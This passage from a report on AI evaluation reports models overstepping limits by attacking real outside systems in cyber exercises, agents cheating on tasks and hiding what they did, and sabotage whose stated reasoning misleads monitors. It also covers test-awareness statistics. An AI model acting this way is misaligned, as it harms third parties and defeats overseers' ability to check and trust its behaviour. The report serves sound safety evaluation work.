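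Redwood Research points out that a policy-gradient algorithm reinforces each action according to the discounted return from that action onwards, not the reward for the whole episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1.5 that arrives in five steps is worth 0.89 now, less than an immediate reward of 1. A model that maximised the discounted return from each action would take the 1, while a model that maximised the total reward for the episode would wait for the 1.5. Language-model training usually gives one reward at the end, in which case both objectives lead to the same behaviour. The difference matters because a model with the per-action objective would have less reason to coordinate its actions over a long period.

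Testing the claim about variety requires a different experiment that changes the environment before training. *Physics of RL* proposes one that starts with single tasks. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a measurable advantage, and fine-tune a language model until it does so in a known share of attempts. They would train copies on one task at a time, check whether the share follows the predicted S-shaped curve, and measure how much of the change carries over to the other tasks. They would then train more copies on increasingly large sets of tasks. If the toy model is right, a lower starting share should be enough as the set grows.

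Such an experiment should hold the total number of training attempts fixed, because otherwise a model with more tasks would also get more practice. It should also include a general alternative, such as working out what the user wants, on tasks where the grader is sometimes wrong. The comparison of o3 at different points in training cannot replace this experiment, because the later version had trained for longer, and the effect of longer training is separate from the effect of more varied tasks.

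## What tests before deployment can establish

Forecasts from a model's training history are still too rough to rely on, so developers also test the finished model before releasing it. They want to know how it will behave in use, but a test only shows how it behaved in a situation the testers thought of and could build.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of the situations it will meet in use, and testers draw $n$ of those situations independently at random. The chance that they see no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

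$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 of them.

Random tests are especially poor at exposing a proxy goal. If one situation in 10,000 separates the intended goal from the proxy, 1,000 random tests have only a 9.5 per cent chance of including such a situation. A model that pursues the proxy would have at least a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000. Testers would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such situation. A model that handles a million tasks a day would encounter about 100 such situations daily.

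The tests also have to be independent, but testers often run the same scenario many times. If 1,000 tests consist of 20 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and the model does the same thing on every attempt at a scenario, they provide only as much evidence as 50 tests, and the bound rises to 5.8 per cent.

A larger problem is that use includes situations unlike any of the tests. If no test covers a share $u$ of the situations in use, a clean record sets no limit on how often the model fails in them, so

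$$\text{failure rate in use} \le (1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u.$$

If $u$ is 1 per cent, 1,000 clean tests give a bound of 1.3 per cent, and a million only reduce it to 1.0 per cent.

A task can differ from the tests simply by being longer. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step will do so at least once in 0.5 per cent of 50-step tests but in 18 per cent of 2,000-step tasks. These figures assume that the risk per step stays constant, which it may not. In the game of apples and shields, the agent collected useless shields only after the monsters were gone, so a short test would have missed this behaviour.

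### Models that recognise tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not show that it behaved better because of that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same whether or not the model suspects a test. If a model were invariant, testers could interpret its results in the usual way, whatever it suspected.

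Test results could be badly misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a possible test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tasks it does not flag as possible tests, and in none of the tasks it does flag. If it flags 96 per cent of tests, it misbehaves in only 0.2 per cent of all tests, and 1,000 tests have about a 14 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour. If it flags no tasks in real use, it misbehaves 25 times as often there as in the tests.

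Testers could discard every test in which the model was suspicious, but that would leave only 40 out of 1,000. If the model passed all 40, testers could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 7 per cent, and those 40 tests are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the share was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. The tests that a model does not recognise may therefore be those with the least at stake.

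How often the model suspects that it is being tested during real use also matters. A model that mistook most real tasks for tests might behave well both in tests and in real use, but its good behaviour would then depend on that mistake.

Anthropic has some evidence about how test awareness affects behaviour. It used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its automated audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The direction is not obvious, because a model may behave worse if it thinks it is in a simulation and nothing real is at stake.

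### Tests that touched the real internet

The cybersecurity incidents that preceded Anthropic's review of its training environments show how a test can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined why the models acted as they did and added a fourth incident to the three disclosed in July.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. Four models took unauthorised actions against outside systems over seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

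The models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, so Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of output from the model's run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs of a real network raised the share of attempts in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise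 about 45 per cent of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22 per cent of those attempts the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both failings before, so it does not regard them as a new kind of misalignment.

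The models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope because it shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped once it realised its error. But when the researchers reran the episode from that point, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

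A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of attempts when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. A short test that starts from a clean history cannot reproduce the tendency to continue that built up during the run.

In a sealed exercise, "get the hidden data" and "get the hidden data without touching outside systems" require the same actions because the model cannot reach outside systems. The misconfiguration made outside systems reachable, so the two goals required different actions. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no intended solution within its scope.

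A few tests with internet access would probably have revealed the problem, though more tests of the old kind would not have. In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during an exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem at least once.

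Anthropic then built a simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of the test.

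*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. In AISI's replications, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognises the test.

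### Different models on the same tests

Giving several models the same tests avoids some of these problems, because any difference between their results must come from the models or from chance. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

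| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

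The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between the best OpenAI model and the Claude models, but not for the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

Test recognition complicates the comparison. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Fable may therefore also recognise that it is being tested, and cheat less as a result. But AISI's 96 per cent came from alignment evaluations, and everyday tasks like Gray Swan's may be harder to recognise as tests.

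A cheating rate also depends on the test. AISI ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating.

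Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions, so the ranking of models may also change with the prompt. A company choosing an agent can learn from Gray Swan's results that some models are much riskier than others, but it cannot assume a rate of 0.8 per cent in its own work.

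### Arguing from earlier models

Testers change a finished policy's environment and record what it does. Developers also argue from earlier models, which requires knowing what policy a slightly different training process would produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines both kinds of evidence about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

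One of its main claims is that severe, unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Anthropic's verdict on such misalignment | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Unlikely | Similar training gives similar behaviour |
| Experiments with training designed to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely | Those experiments resemble production training closely enough to be a guide to it |
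| Knowledge of how Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely | People can judge from the training process what behaviour it will produce |
| Alignment tests on the new models | Unlikely | Models behave in tests as they do in use |

The first inference, which depends most directly on similar training, has some support. Successive models from one company share much of their data, methods and tasks. Gray Swan's results match for the two Claude models and nearly match for the two GPT-6.2 models. As described earlier, previous training runs also helped predict which problems a model would learn to solve in a new run.

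But "similar" is hard to define in advance. Changing one line of the training prompt, 5 per cent of the training tasks or just the random seed can noticeably alter what a model learns. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded from its own tests that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Mythos 5 was an outlier among Claude models on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, but Anthropic learned this only after the incidents.

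The number of earlier models is also small. If each training run had the same independent chance of producing a severely misaligned model, ten good models in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that this chance was below 26 per cent. Running a million tests on each model would not change that figure. To reach a stronger conclusion, Anthropic would have to assume that new models closely resemble old ones, and that assumption is in doubt.

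The argument also requires that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in the earlier models, so it relies on another claim in the Risk Report, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight undetected. Even if models conceal nothing, tests that omit the same situation for every model will miss the same failure every time. Anthropic did not find the fourth cybersecurity incident, from January 2026, until August. That incident was not severe and pervasive in the Risk Report's sense, but it shows that the absence of known problems in earlier models is weaker evidence than it seems.

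Knowledge of the training process is probably the weakest of the four. After the incidents, Anthropic searched its training data back to the Claude 4 models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The behaviour appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common during training. Anthropic could not explain a known habit even with full access to the training process, so it would probably struggle to rule out unknown habits before deployment. It may still be able to rule out a strong, general pressure towards misalignment, so its verdict of "somewhat unlikely" is reasonable.

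The incidents do not refute the claim about pervasive misalignment, because the models misbehaved in an unusual context and kept to the exercise. They are more relevant to the Risk Report's separate claim that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. The argument from earlier models supports that claim less strongly, because a model may never have encountered the context that triggers the problem. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with models recognising tests and the possibility that behaviour changes suddenly as models grow.

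### Better tests and monitoring

Testers can build situations in which two goals lead to different behaviour instead of waiting for random sampling to produce them. Suppose again that one in 10,000 tasks in use involves such a situation. If a model behaves well in 300 tests of these situations, its failure rate in them is at most about 1 per cent, so they contribute at most about one failure per million tasks. Random testing would need about three million tasks without a failure to set the same limit. The smaller number of tests is enough only if testers know which proxy to look for, how common the situations are and whether the model recognises the tests.

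Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no solution in scope to its pre-release tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure that purpose-built scenarios exposed in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source program for alignment testing, to simulate realistic deployment environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI lab as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also measured how well the models could distinguish tests from deployment, which indicates how far a finding of no sabotage can be trusted.

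Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its awareness of the test and run the same scenario again. The difference between the two results would estimate the effect that cheema wants Anthropic to report, if the intervention does not affect other behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because they may be unable to verify safety claims about the most capable models without it.

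Sampling real use avoids the need to build a realistic test. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Internal use provides real tasks before the public has access, though employees may ask for different things than customers do. A gradual release then provides samples from the deployment distribution itself.

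The value of such samples depends on the share of failures that the monitor detects. If that share is $d$ and the monitor raises no alarm in $n$ tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/(dn)$. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of failures gives a bound of about 0.04 per cent after 10,000 tasks without an alarm. If the monitor never detects a particular kind of failure, $d$ is zero for that kind and the samples put no bound on its rate.

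When Anthropic ran newer monitors on the incident transcripts, it found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that judge only the finished work can be misled when a model's presentation of that work doesn't match its reasoning. AISI gave Mythos Preview a history that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65 per cent of the cases where the model continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its presentation of the work disagreed, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Claude models.

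Developers can search stored records again once they know what to look for. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered about 481 million, of which an automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that controlling advanced models should depend less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Live monitoring can block an action before it takes effect, and Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Searching records afterwards can prevent a repeat, but it comes too late to stop irreversible harm.
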